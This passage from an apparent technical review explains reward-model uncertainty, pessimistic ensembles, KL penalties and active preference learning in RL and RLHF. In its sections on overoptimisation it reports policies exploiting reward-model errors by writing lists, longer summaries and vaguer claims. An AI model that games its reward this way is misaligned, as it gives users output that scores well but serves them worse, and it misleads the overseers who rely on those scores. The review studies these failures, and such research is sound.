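$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_a\Big(Q(s,a)-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[\max\big(Q_r(s,\varnothing)-Q_r(s,a),\,0\big)\big]\Big).$$

Here Q is the expected future reward after action a in state s, Q_r is the same quantity under candidate reward r, and ∅ means doing nothing. Inaction is therefore the safe baseline and never incurs a penalty.

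The researchers tested this in a small cooking gridworld, where the agent can irreversibly turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or toast. One source assigned a reward of 3 to cake, the other assigned 3 to toast, and both assigned 1 to pasta. The MIRD agent made dough, because neither source on its own would lead to pasta. The variant MIRD-IF allows for errors in individual weights, so its candidate reward functions include one that values only pasta, and its agent left the flour alone.

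Which agent behaved better depends on how reliable the sources are, and the paper uses the same set-up to illustrate both answers. Leaving the flour alone wastes an opportunity if the sources are right that pasta is second best, but making dough destroys the best option if each source has overrated its favourite dish.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues add that in a new environment it is crucial for the candidates to include the true reward, since producing the right behaviour in the old one is no longer enough. A worst-case planner doesn't need a condition this strict, but their agent is supposed to learn the true reward later, and Bayesian updating can't raise a candidate's probability from zero. MIRD-IF is more likely than MIRD to include the true reward, but it makes the agent hesitate more.

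### Behaviour that people rarely compared

People may have compared some trajectories in a fixed preference dataset far more often than others. *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each trajectory would beat an average one. It represents this probability with a Beta distribution, whose two parameters act like counts of wins and losses. Counts of 6 and 4 give the same 60 percent estimate as counts of 60 and 40, but the standard deviation is 15 percentage points instead of 5.

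This distribution is the prior for a reward model that predicts the mean and spread of the reward at each step. The policy is then trained to maximise the CVaR of its return. Xu and colleagues tested the method, UA-PbRL, on simulated mazes and robots with risky regions, where noise disturbed the agent's movements. The table compares UA-PbRL with standard preference-based reinforcement learning over 100 test episodes, repeated with four random seeds.

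| Task | Method | Average return | Average of the worst tenth | Steps in risky regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second of three mazes | Standard | 63.2 | 42.3 | 121.2 |
| | UA-PbRL | 65.4 | 53.1 | 5.2 |
| Four-legged robot | Standard | −1,815 | −3,092 | 58.4 |
| | UA-PbRL | −1,896 | −2,215 | 21.8 |
| Swimming robot | Standard | −2,822 | −4,513 | 332.9 |
| | UA-PbRL | −2,913 | −3,498 | 113.6 |

For both robots, UA-PbRL improved the worst episodes but slightly lowered average return. Both parts of the method contributed. On the four-legged robot, replacing the learned prior with a uniform one raised the number of risky steps from 21.8 to 44.4, and maximising average return instead of CVaR raised it to 53.2.

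But this isn't a test of unfamiliar environments, because the same regions were noisy during data collection and testing. The noise is a property of the environment, so a risk-averse agent would have reason to avoid it even if it were certain of the reward. The researchers also generated the preference labels partly from the number of risky steps, so the data already discouraged entering those regions. The results show that the method produces risk-averse behaviour, but not how much of it comes from uncertainty about the reward.

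### When caution leaves the agent inactive

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their agent avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, so it would walk around an unfamiliar pot of gold. In the three-weight example, the robot gives up an average of 2 points per crossing by taking the detour, and avoids a 10 percent chance of losing 19. That may be a reasonable trade when the unfamiliar ground could be lava that would destroy the robot, but it would be a poor one if the ground were red gravel and the worst outcome were a scratch.

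A cautious agent loses more when there is no detour. If the robot can only cross the lava or stand still, and standing still is worth 0, a worst-case planner never moves. This is harmless for a robot in a field but could be dangerous for a car on a motorway, where stopping isn't safe. Krasheninnikov and colleagues saw a mild form of the problem when their sources disagreed about cake and toast. The sensible action was to make dough, which is useful for both, but MIRD and MIRD-IF occasionally did nothing.

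Giving the average more weight gets the agent moving again but brings back the risk. With α at 0.9, the robot without a detour starts to cross when λ exceeds 0.71, though the chance that the ground is deadly is still 10 percent. The agent can tell good surprises from bad ones only with new information, which is why Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to the designer to be essential. Brown and colleagues tried adding information in *Breakout*. They ranked one game from the 401-point policy above all the original demonstrations and one from the idle policy below them. The lower bound rose from −370 to 289 for the strong policy and fell from 1 to −13.5 for the idle one.

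## Does penalising uncertain rewards stop language models from exploiting them?

The robots in the previous experiments faced unfamiliar conditions because someone changed the map, but optimisation alone can lead a language model to produce text unlike the reward model's training data. One remedy, usually called *pessimism*, is to lower the reward wherever the reward model is uncertain. It helped in the first large experiments, in 2023, but the results differed on how much of the problem remained.

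### Best-of-n, policy training and overoptimisation

Developers use a reward model in two main ways. *Best-of-n selection* leaves the language model as it is, generates n responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest reward. *Policy training* changes the language model's weights, usually with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that makes many small updates. The objective is

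$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where π_ref is the reference policy and β is the price of moving away from it. The best policy under this objective multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r/β) and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

The KL divergence also measures the amount of optimisation. For best-of-n selection it is at most log n − (n−1)/n, which is 0.19 for n = 2, 3.2 for n = 64 and 8.4 for n = 12,500. An *overoptimisation curve* plots the learned reward and the true quality against the KL divergence. The learned reward keeps rising, while the true quality typically rises and then falls.

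Rare errors are enough to produce such a curve. Suppose one response in 5,000 is nonsense that gets the reward model's top score. Best-of-2 selection then returns nonsense for about 0.04 percent of prompts, best-of-64 for 1.3 percent, and best-of-12,500 for 92 percent.

Drawing these curves with human judges would take a very large number of ratings, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the judges with a *gold reward model*. The gold model labels pairs of responses, smaller reward models are trained on those labels, and the gold model then scores the optimised policy's responses.

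### Three ways to combine an ensemble

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning the scores r₁, …, r_K of an ensemble into one reward:

- the mean;
- the minimum, which they call worst-case optimisation;
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, which they call uncertainty-weighted optimisation.

The ensemble's mean isn't pessimistic, since one member with a large enough error can raise it. The minimum protects the policy as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the response. The variance rule falls between the two and requires choosing λ.

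If eight of ten reward models score a response at 1 and the other two at −1, the mean is 0.6 and the minimum is −1. The variance (dividing by ten) is 0.64, so with λ = 0.5 the third rule gives 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.28.

### One formula that contains all three

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the three rules from a single expression. Let p be the distribution of plausible rewards for a response, such as the ten scores with equal weight. An imaginary adversary may replace p with any other distribution Q, and wants the average reward to be low, but pays b for each unit of KL divergence between Q and p. The effective reward is what remains after the adversary's best move:

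$$\tilde r=\min_Q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+b\,\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\Big\}.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to Q to zero gives Q(r) = p(r)e^{−r/b}/C, where C is the average of e^{−r/b} under p. The adversary thus shifts weight towards low scores, and shifts more of it when b is small. For this Q, log(Q/p) equals −r/b − log C, so the adversary's payment is −E_Q[r] − b log C. The first part cancels against the average reward, which leaves

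$$\tilde r=-b\,\log\,\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/b}\big].$$

With a very large b the adversary can't afford to change anything, and the formula returns the mean. As b approaches zero, the lowest score dominates the average, and the formula returns the minimum. Between these extremes it expands into a series,

$$\tilde r=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2b}+\frac{\kappa_3}{6b^2}-\dots,$$

where μ is the mean, σ² the variance and κ₃ a measure of lopsidedness. If the plausible rewards follow a Gaussian, every term after the second is zero and the variance rule is exact, with λ = 1/(2b). The table applies the formula to the ten models.

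| b | Adversary's weight on the two low scores | Effective reward | Mean minus variance/2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23% | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 65% | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 0.2 | almost 100% | −0.68 | −1.00 |
| 0.1 | almost 100% | −0.84 | −2.60 |

At b = 1 the variance rule gives a slightly too high score, because it ignores the skew caused by two scores far below the rest. At b = 0.1 it gives −2.6, which is lower than the score from any of the ten models. A policy trained with this rule would favour a response that all ten models score at −2 over one that eight of them score at 1. The exact formula avoids this error because its result is never below the lowest of the ten scores.

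Pessimism doesn't follow from uncertainty alone. Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic version with the signs reversed, b log E[e^{r/b}], from a Bayesian model in which a response is "optimal" with probability proportional to e^{r/b}. This version gives the split response 0.81, above its mean of 0.6. The case for pessimism is that optimising the reward selects responses with high scores, and these are more likely than random responses to owe their scores to errors.

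The derivation also does not determine the size of the penalty. Hahami and colleagues recommend setting b equal to the KL coefficient β, which would fix λ, but they acknowledge that the two parameters serve different purposes and that they equate them for simplicity. Coste and colleagues used a much smaller penalty, combining λ = 0.5 with a KL coefficient of 0.01, for which the recommended λ would be 50. With λ = 50, the split response would score −31.4. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely chosen λ may compensate for badly calibrated variances. Their paper contains no experiments, so their recommended value remains untested.

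Small ensembles also estimate uncertainty poorly. With five members, the estimated variance of a Gaussian is typically off by about 71 percent. If each member has an independent 20 percent chance of detecting a bad response, all five miss it 33 percent of the time. With only three members, all of them miss it 51 percent of the time. Their scores then agree, and every rule for combining them returns the same inflated reward.

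### The two founding experiments

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al.), the other early study of these rules, used real human preferences instead of labels from a gold model.

| | Coste and colleagues | Eisenstein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model sizes | 7 million, 44 million, 1.3 billion | 220 million, 770 million, 3 billion |
| Policy | Pythia, 1.4 billion | T5-large for summaries, PaLM-2-XXS for dialogue |
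| Source of preferences | 7-billion gold model, with 0 or 25% of labels flipped | People |
| Members of an ensemble | Five with different fine-tuning seeds | Five with different pretraining or fine-tuning seeds |
| Largest n in best-of-n | 12,500 | 64 |
| Judge of the results | The same gold model | A larger T5 reward model, and PaLM-2-Large |

Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels because human annotators disagree with one another at about that rate. All five ensemble members learned from the same 46,000 prompts and differed only in the random starting weights of the final layer and the order of the data.

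In best-of-n selection with 44-million-parameter reward models, ensembles raised the final gold score over single models by about 30 percent with clean labels and about 75 percent with noisy ones. Selecting by the ensemble's minimum reward, or by its mean reward with a penalty for variance, showed no overoptimisation up to n = 12,500. Selecting by the mean alone led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy.

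Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in policy training. Without a KL penalty, both pessimistic rules reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small penalty of β = 0.01 eliminated the rest without noticeably lowering the policy's score. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be β = 0.2, and the resulting policy scored significantly lower.

The table shows how often the final response beat the one obtained using a single reward model, with 25 percent label noise. These win rates let us distinguish the benefit of averaging from that of pessimism.

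| Reward model size | Rule | Best-of-n | Policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | Mean | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| 7 million | Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 61.3% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | Mean | 72.3% | 56.2% |
| 1.3 billion | Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 73.8% | 63.1% |

Plain averaging brought most of the gain in best-of-n selection, but in policy training with the smallest reward models, nearly all of the gain came from the penalty. Best-of-n can only choose among responses that the original model writes, whereas policy training can keep moving towards a response that a few members overrate. The variance between members during training fits this explanation. With noisy labels, it grew to about 2.5 times its starting value when the policy maximised the mean, but to only about 1.2 times when the policy maximised the variance rule.

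The single reward model with the highest validation loss was among those that didn't overoptimise, while others with lower losses did, so ordinary test data didn't reveal which models were safe to optimise. Preventing overoptimisation also didn't guarantee true answers. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy trained on a single reward model wrote a long, repetitive paragraph about a "major hub". The two policies trained with the pessimistic rules stayed closer to the question but gave wrong distances to the airport, 43 and 70 miles.

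### When every member makes the same mistake

Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, using five pretraining seeds and five fine-tuning seeds for each pretraining seed. The 25 performed almost equally well on ordinary test data. For example, the 3-billion-parameter models for summaries of Reddit posts had an average accuracy of 71.4 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Optimisation made their scores diverge. When one of these models picked the best of 64 summaries, its average score for the chosen summary was 2.21 higher than for a random one. The increase was 1.96 when scored by models with the same pretraining, and only 1.68 when scored by models with a different pretraining. Reward models that share a pretraining run therefore also share some of the errors that selection exploits.

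Ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds therefore did better. The table shows the share of prompts on which the larger T5 judge preferred the selected response to one from the unoptimised policy.

| Reward model | Summaries, 220 million | Summaries, 3 billion | Dialogue, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 68.5% | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Fine-tuning seeds, mean | 70.0% | 87.3% | 80.5% |
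| Pretraining seeds, mean | 72.1% | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Pretraining seeds, mean minus standard deviation | 73.1% | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Pretraining seeds, minimum | 72.7% | 88.3% | 79.2% |

The pessimistic rules beat the mean only for the smallest reward models, by a point or less, and did slightly worse than the mean for the 3-billion-parameter models. Where the ensemble members came from mattered more than the choice of rule.

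Policy training moved the policy much further from the reference policy and revealed the limits of all these ensembles. The next table shows the judge's average score for dialogue with 220-million-parameter reward models at three KL penalty strengths.

| β | Single | Fine-tuning seeds, mean | Pretraining seeds, mean | Pretraining seeds, mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 | 1.34 |
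| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.70 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 | 0.64 |

As the penalty weakened, the single reward model's policies collapsed. The pretraining ensemble allowed a weaker penalty and reached a higher peak score, but it eventually overoptimised too. Subtracting the standard deviation made this overoptimisation worse. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the pretraining ensemble's score was still rising at β = 0.01, so the larger size delayed the decline beyond the range tested.

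Even these scores may be too favourable, because the T5 judge was trained on the same human preferences as the reward models. PaLM-2-Large, which wasn't trained on those preferences, also rated the ensembles higher, but with this judge the win rate fell more often as policies moved further from the reference.

Eisenstein and colleagues then examined the optimised policies' responses. In the dialogue data, about 8 percent of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. After training, the share rose to roughly 50 percent for policies trained with the ensemble and with three of its individual members. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. On a third task, which rewarded factual consistency, the policies wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, since a summary with fewer specific claims is harder to contradict. These patterns appeared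 even when the ensemble members had different pretraining seeds. All the members gave high rewards to the same features, so disagreement between them never identified the responses as risky.

Each member learned a boundary between better and worse responses from the training pairs, and members tend to disagree near that boundary. When the policy produced lists, it moved far beyond the boundary, into a region where all members extrapolated in the same direction, so disagreement failed to flag the lists. Eisenstein and colleagues expect Monte Carlo dropout and epistemic neural networks to fail in the same way, because neither accounts for how far an input is from the training data.

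### Why the two papers sound different

Coste and colleagues wrote that pessimistic ensembles practically eliminate overoptimisation in best-of-n selection, while Eisenstein and colleagues wrote in their title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking. Their measurements conflict less than their summaries, since both found that ensembles beat single reward models and that policy training still needs a KL penalty.

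Much of the remaining difference comes from the choice of judge. When a gold model both provides the labels and evaluates the final outputs, its preferences are correct by definition. If it overrates lists, five reward models that learn to overrate lists have made no error. The only errors that count are those the small models add through noise, limited capacity and chance, and an ensemble is good at removing the part that differs between members. Human preferences also have systematic biases, such as a slight preference for longer summaries, and a policy can exaggerate a bias that every member has learned.

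Noise also matters. The 7-million and 44-million-parameter models were small and had a quarter of their labels flipped, so much of their error may vary from one ensemble member to another. *Helping or Herding?* fits this explanation, since the pessimistic rules performed better on summaries with its smallest reward models. This can't be the whole explanation, because Coste and colleagues also found that the variance penalty helped at 1.3 billion parameters.

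The third difference is how far each experiment optimised its policies. Coste and colleagues plotted their curves over the course of training runs. Most runs lasted 3,000 steps, although an extension to 10,000 steps remained stable. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy for 20,000 steps at each value of β. They point out that a policy partway through a run may not have reached the highest reward available at its distance from the reference policy, so it may not have found the worst exploits.

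The experiment with human preferences is better evidence of what happens in deployment. But neither study asked people to judge the final policies, and both used policies far smaller than current commercial models.

### Cheaper ways to get a penalty

Five complete reward models take up a lot of memory during policy training. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, instead put three linear heads on one backbone, trained the backbone along with them, and used the minimum of the three scores. The policy and the reward models had 1.3 billion parameters, the gold model had 6.7 billion, and a quarter of the labels were wrong.

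Over three random seeds, three reward heads on a shared backbone reached about the same gold score as three separate reward models, while a single reward model led to overoptimisation. The shared design stores one backbone of 1.3 billion parameters, compared with 3.9 billion for three separate backbones. It also needed only one pass over the training data, whereas the separate models needed three passes each, or nine in total, to prevent overoptimisation.

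Ahmed and colleagues compared only ensembles of three members, because they read earlier work as showing no gain from a fourth or fifth. But Coste and colleagues reported a noticeable gap between three members and four, and little change after that. Three heads may therefore match a full ensemble of three and still perform worse than one of five. The labels also came from a gold model, so this test, too, couldn't detect a preference that the gold model shares with all three heads.

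Zhai and colleagues (2023) trained ensembles of adapters in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*. Eisenstein and colleagues note that all members still start from one pretrained model, so they lack the variation in pretraining that mattered most in their own results.

*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) applies the Laplace approximation to adapters, so it needs only one trained model. This saves computation but doesn't make the variance estimate more reliable. The plausible weights follow a Gaussian. If the reward is close to linear in the weights, the plausible rewards also follow a Gaussian, and subtracting the penalty σ²/2b from the mean reward gives the exact effective reward instead of a truncated series.

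### What pessimism can guarantee

For rewards that are linear in known features, pessimism comes with a theorem. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) proved one in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, and the core of the argument takes only a few lines. Let z̄_π be the average feature vector of what policy π writes, and let v be the feature vector of a baseline to compare it with. With the matrix H from the Bayesian linear head, the uncertainty about a whole policy is

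$$u(\pi)=\sqrt{(\bar z_\pi-v)^\top H^{-1}(\bar z_\pi-v)}.$$

Suppose the true weights θ* lie within a distance B of the learned weights θ̂, where H sets the scale of distance in each direction. Then the true value of any policy lies within B·u(π) of its estimated value. A pessimistic learner gives each policy the lower end of this range and picks the policy π̂ with the highest lower end. For every other policy π,

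$$\text{value}(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\text{lower end}(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\text{lower end}(\pi)\;\ge\;\text{value}(\pi)-2B\,u(\pi).$$

The limit on the shortfall depends only on the uncertainty about the policy we want to find. The data must therefore cover the directions in which a good policy differs from the baseline, which is the *coverage condition*, but they need not cover bad policies. A learner that maximises the estimated reward without a penalty lacks this protection. The limit on its shortfall is B·u(π) plus B times the uncertainty about the policy it picked, and it may well have picked that policy because of an error in the estimate.

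In the robot example, the uncertainty was 0.4 for the detour and 2.06 for the shortcut through lava. The set must extend to B = 10 to include the lava-averse reward, whose lava weight is −10. The lower ends are then 0 for the detour and −15.6 for the shortcut, so the pessimistic robot takes the detour. Under the theorem, a pessimistic learner falls at most 8 points short of the detour's value, and a learner that trusts the estimate falls at most 24.6 points short. In this example, a robot that trusts the estimate walks through the lava and loses 19 points.

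However, the guarantee depends heavily on the choice of B. Comparisons on lava-free ground can't show that B has to be 10 instead of 1, so in directions without data, the limit on the size of the true weights is an assumption. The guarantee also requires the true reward to be a linear function of the features, and no value of B makes up for a feature that the backbone lacks.

Here the adversary chooses one reward function for the whole policy, whereas the ensemble rules choose separately for each response. Suppose nobody knows whether people prefer a formal or an informal style, and a policy writes half its responses in each. Penalising each response separately would lower the reward of all of them. But a single reward function that scores one style lower scores the other higher, so relative to a neutral baseline the uncertainty cancels and the policy is not penalised. *Overcoming Reward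 Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of pessimism to train language models. The policy maximises the worst reward within a set calculated from the reward model's last layer, so there is no ensemble to train. Eisenstein and colleagues object that the set covers only the uncertainty due to a limited sample of preferences, and leaves out errors in the pretrained representations.

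### Pessimism or a stronger KL penalty?

A KL penalty needs no uncertainty estimate and takes little extra compute, so it is the baseline for measuring any gain from pessimism about uncertain rewards. The best policy under this penalty multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(reward/β), where β is the penalty's weight, and then normalises. Suppose the reference policy produces a certain response once in a million times, and the reward model gives it 5 points when it deserves 0 and gives every other response 0. With β = 1, the response becomes about 148 times as likely but stays rare, at 0.015 percent. With β = 0.2, the factor before normalising is 72 billion, and the policy produces almost nothing else. The response reaches 50 percent probability at about β = 0.36.

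At β = 1, the KL penalty also makes the policy almost never write an equally rare response that truly deserves 5 points. Eisenstein and colleagues raise this objection, noting that developers want a policy to move away from the reference policy when the improvement is certain. An uncertainty penalty can, in principle, lower the reward of only the overrated response, if the reward models disagree about it.

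The experiments support using both an ensemble and a KL penalty. Coste and colleagues could weaken the KL penalty by a factor of 20 once they used a pessimistic ensemble. In the dialogue results above, the best score was 1.43 with a single reward model (β = 0.1) and 1.75 with a pretraining ensemble (β = 0.05). But the same ensemble scored only 1.22 with β = 0.025. A developer who adds an ensemble and then removes most of the KL penalty could therefore do worse than one who keeps a single reward model and a strong penalty.

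The KL penalty can also fail to keep the policy where the reward model is reliable. It keeps the policy near the reference policy, but the reward model is reliable near its training data. That data can differ from the reference policy's outputs if the compared responses came from other models, as they often do.

### Refitting the reward model to where the policy has gone

Pessimism accepts that the reward model is wrong on the policy's new responses and discounts it there. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to make it less wrong, without new labels. They stop policy training at intervals and retrain the reward model on the old comparisons, with more weight on pairs that the current policy would be likely to write. The weight of a pair is

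$$w=\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)\,\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)},$$

where π is the current policy and π_ref is the policy that wrote the compared responses.

Reweighting the training pairs to match the current policy's answers helps when a reward model is too simple to be right everywhere. Suppose people prefer longer answers up to 100 words and shorter ones beyond that, but the reward model can only learn that longer is better or that longer is worse. If 90 of 100 training pairs contain answers below 100 words and 10 contain answers above, it learns that longer is better, and the policy starts to write long answers. When the policy would produce 10 pairs below 100 words for every 90 above, each training pair below 100 words gets a weight of 1/9 and each pair above gets a weight of 9. The reward model then learns that longer is worse, which is correct for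 most of the answers the policy now writes.

With unlimited data, the reweighted model converges to the best available approximation on the current policy's responses, which an ordinary reward model generally does not. With limited data, the error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight. Ackermann and colleagues trained summarisation policies in two or three stages, moving the reference point of the KL penalty to the latest policy after each stage. They used an 8-billion-parameter gold model to judge the results against reference summaries.

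| Policy | Standard policy training | Reweighted, three stages |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 64.9% | 79.8% |

The first row averages three random seeds, and each of the other rows uses one. On short chatbot instructions, the gains were smaller, about three to four points. When the language model GPT-4.1 nano provided the labels and verdicts instead of the gold model, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0 to 70.4 percent. Tuning β in standard training helped, but no setting reached the reweighted method's gold score.

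It is less clear that the reweighting caused the improvement. In a separate run with a single seed, standard training won 59.6 percent of comparisons. Moving the reference point of the KL penalty while keeping the old reward model raised this to 67.5 percent, and the full method reached 71.7 percent. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came without any change to the reward model.

The weights were also nearly equal. Because raw weights vary so widely, Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power of 0.001, which shrinks a hundredfold difference between two pairs to 0.5 percent. When they tested different powers, the win rate varied between 70.0 and 74.3 percent with no clear pattern, so random variation could account for much of the remaining four points. A comparison with a reward model retrained on equal weights would settle whether the weighting helped.

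Reweighting addresses the case where a reward model fits the wrong part of its data, while pessimism over an ensemble addresses the case where several reward models fit the same data but differ elsewhere. Ackermann and colleagues suggest combining the two. Neither method supplies missing evidence. For example, if no comparison includes lava, reweighting can't teach the robot about it.

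## Does asking where the model is unsure save human labels?

A few comparisons that include lava would teach the robot's reward model about lava, which neither pessimism nor reweighting can do. But people's time is expensive, so active learning asks them only the questions from which the reward model is likely to learn most. To show that this saves labels, an experiment has to show that the reward model learns more from these questions than from the same number picked at random.

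### What makes a comparison informative

Take a set of plausible reward functions, each of which gives some probability p that a person will choose the first of two items. The *expected information gain* of asking is

$$H(\bar p)-\mathbb{E}\,[H(p)],\qquad H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

where p̄ is the average of p over the set. H is the entropy, which is 1 bit for a coin toss and 0 for a certain answer. The first term measures how unpredictable the answer is now. The second measures how unpredictable it would still be if the right reward function were known. The difference is what the answer reveals about the reward function.

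The table assumes that the lava-averse and lava-blind reward functions are equally plausible.

| Comparison | Lava-averse prediction | Lava-blind prediction | Entropy of the answer | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m against 3 m, no lava | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 3 m against 1 m, no lava | 88% | 88% | 0.53 | 0 |
| 5 m with 2 steps in lava against 4 m without | 0% | 73% | 0.95 | 0.53 |
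| 5 m with 2 steps in lava against 1 m without | 0% | 98% | 1.00 | 0.93 |

A rule that picks the comparison with the least predictable answer would rank the two identical walks as high as the last comparison. It would also wrongly favor pairs on which people simply disagree, which may be why picking near-ties gave Gleave and Irving no advantage on summaries.

Ensemble disagreement is a simpler substitute for information gain. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) scores each pair by v(1 − v), where v is the share of reward functions that favour the first item. But counting votes this way can bring the noise problem back. Suppose four reward models put the difference between two almost identical walks at 0.01, 0.01, −0.01 and −0.01. The vote is evenly split, so the pair gets the highest possible score, even though all four models give each walk a nearly 50% chance of being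 preferred. The variance of the predicted probabilities avoids this problem because it is close to zero here.

Near-ties can be useful. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) bases its method on the idea that they are informative because they are the most ambiguous pairs. For the Bayesian linear head, this is right when the two items have very different features, since comparing identical items adds nothing to the head's matrix H. For example, if the true penalty for a step in lava is 10 points, it would be hard to choose between a 12-metre walk with one such step and a 2-metre walk with none, and the answers would help to measure the penalty.

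### Disagreement against random queries in control tasks

Later work on reward learning builds on the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). The agents learned simulated robot tasks and Atari games from people's comparisons of clips lasting one to two seconds. To choose which clips people would compare, the researchers drew ten times as many pairs as they needed and kept those on which the predictions of an ensemble of three reward models varied most.

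Christiano and colleagues then repeated the training with random pairs, using 700 simulated labels for each robot task and 5,500 for each game. In some tasks, selecting pairs by disagreement led to worse performance than selecting them at random. They call their rule a crude approximation and say that the expected value of the information would be a better criterion. They also used only three models. If the rule counts votes, for example, the models can only agree or split two to one on a pair, so all the split pairs get the same score.

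The timing of the labels had a clearer effect. When the researchers collected all the labels at the start of training, the reward models captured only part of the true reward. In *Pong*, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies.

Later results in control are mixed but mostly positive. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) found that choosing queries by ensemble disagreement beat choosing them at random on a simulated running robot, with a larger advantage after 50 initial labels than after 25 or 100. Its explanation is that 25 labels are too few to make the ensemble's disagreement informative, while 100 are enough to train a good reward model without any selection. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022), selecting by disagreement helped on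 some robot-arm tasks, particularly opening a drawer, and made no difference on others.

*LEMUR* (2026) compared random pairs of clips with the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times as large. The uncertain pairs gave a modest gain, but random pairs achieved most of the possible return. The amount of behaviour each question covered mattered much more than how the pairs were chosen. This agrees with the 2017 experiments, in which longer clips were significantly more helpful per comparison.

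### Asking about behaviour that never happened

All these rules select from existing clips. If the robot has only practised on lava-free ground, no clip shows lava, so even a perfect rule can't select one for a human to label.

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, generate the questions instead. Their method, ReQueST, first uses random behaviour to train a model of the environment, which covers likely starting states and the effects of actions. It then searches for an imagined trajectory τ that maximises

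$$J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau),$$

where p(τ) is how likely the environment model considers the trajectory and J measures how useful a label would be. With λ at zero, the result may be incomprehensible to the user, and with a very high λ it may be too ordinary to be worth asking about. The user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. An ensemble of classifiers learns from these labels, and each class has a fixed reward.

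ReQueST generates a separate trajectory for each of four versions of J:

- The first maximises disagreement, measured as the average KL divergence between each classifier's prediction and the ensemble's. This is mathematically the same as the information gain above, applied to three classes.
- The second maximises predicted reward, which brings up behaviour that the reward model may overrate.
- The third minimises predicted reward, which adds unsafe states to the training data.
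- The fourth maximises distance from the trajectories already labelled.

The researchers tested the agent in environments with the same dynamics but different starting states. ReQueST performed at least twice as well as methods adapted from earlier work. In a two-dimensional navigation task, its reward model recognised every unsafe state and its agent never entered one. The other methods didn't learn to recognise any unsafe states, and their agents failed 75 percent of the time.

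This is unusually direct evidence that better questions can make a reward function robust to a shift in states. It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from using uncertainty, since the third version of J selects for unsafe states directly. Reddy and colleagues included the fourth partly because uncertainty estimates are inaccurate early in training. The users were simulated, so the experiments also don't show how reliably people can judge imagined behaviour. The environment model must also be able to produce the dangerous state. If the random behaviour never touched lava, the model would have little data for generating an imagined lava pit.

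### Sending the agent to uncertain states

Another way to get informative clips is to reward the agent for visiting states that the reward model is unsure about. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, train the agent on

$$r_t=\text{mean}_k\,\hat r_k+\beta_t\,\text{std}_k\,\hat r_k,\qquad \beta_t=\beta_0(1-\rho)^t,$$

where the mean and standard deviation run over an ensemble of three reward models, and ρ sets how fast the bonus shrinks. Pessimism subtracts this standard deviation from the reward, while here the agent earns it as a bonus. The two uses are compatible because they belong to different stages. An agent can seek out unfamiliar states while someone is there to judge them, and avoid them later.

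Liang and colleagues added the bonus to PEBBLE, an existing algorithm for learning from preferences, and tested it on a simulated robot arm. A program with access to the true reward answered the questions. The table shows average success rates over five runs.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 10,000 | 98% | 100% |
| | 5,000 | 94% | 99% |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 10,000 | 80% | 100% |
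| | 5,000 | 80% | 90% |
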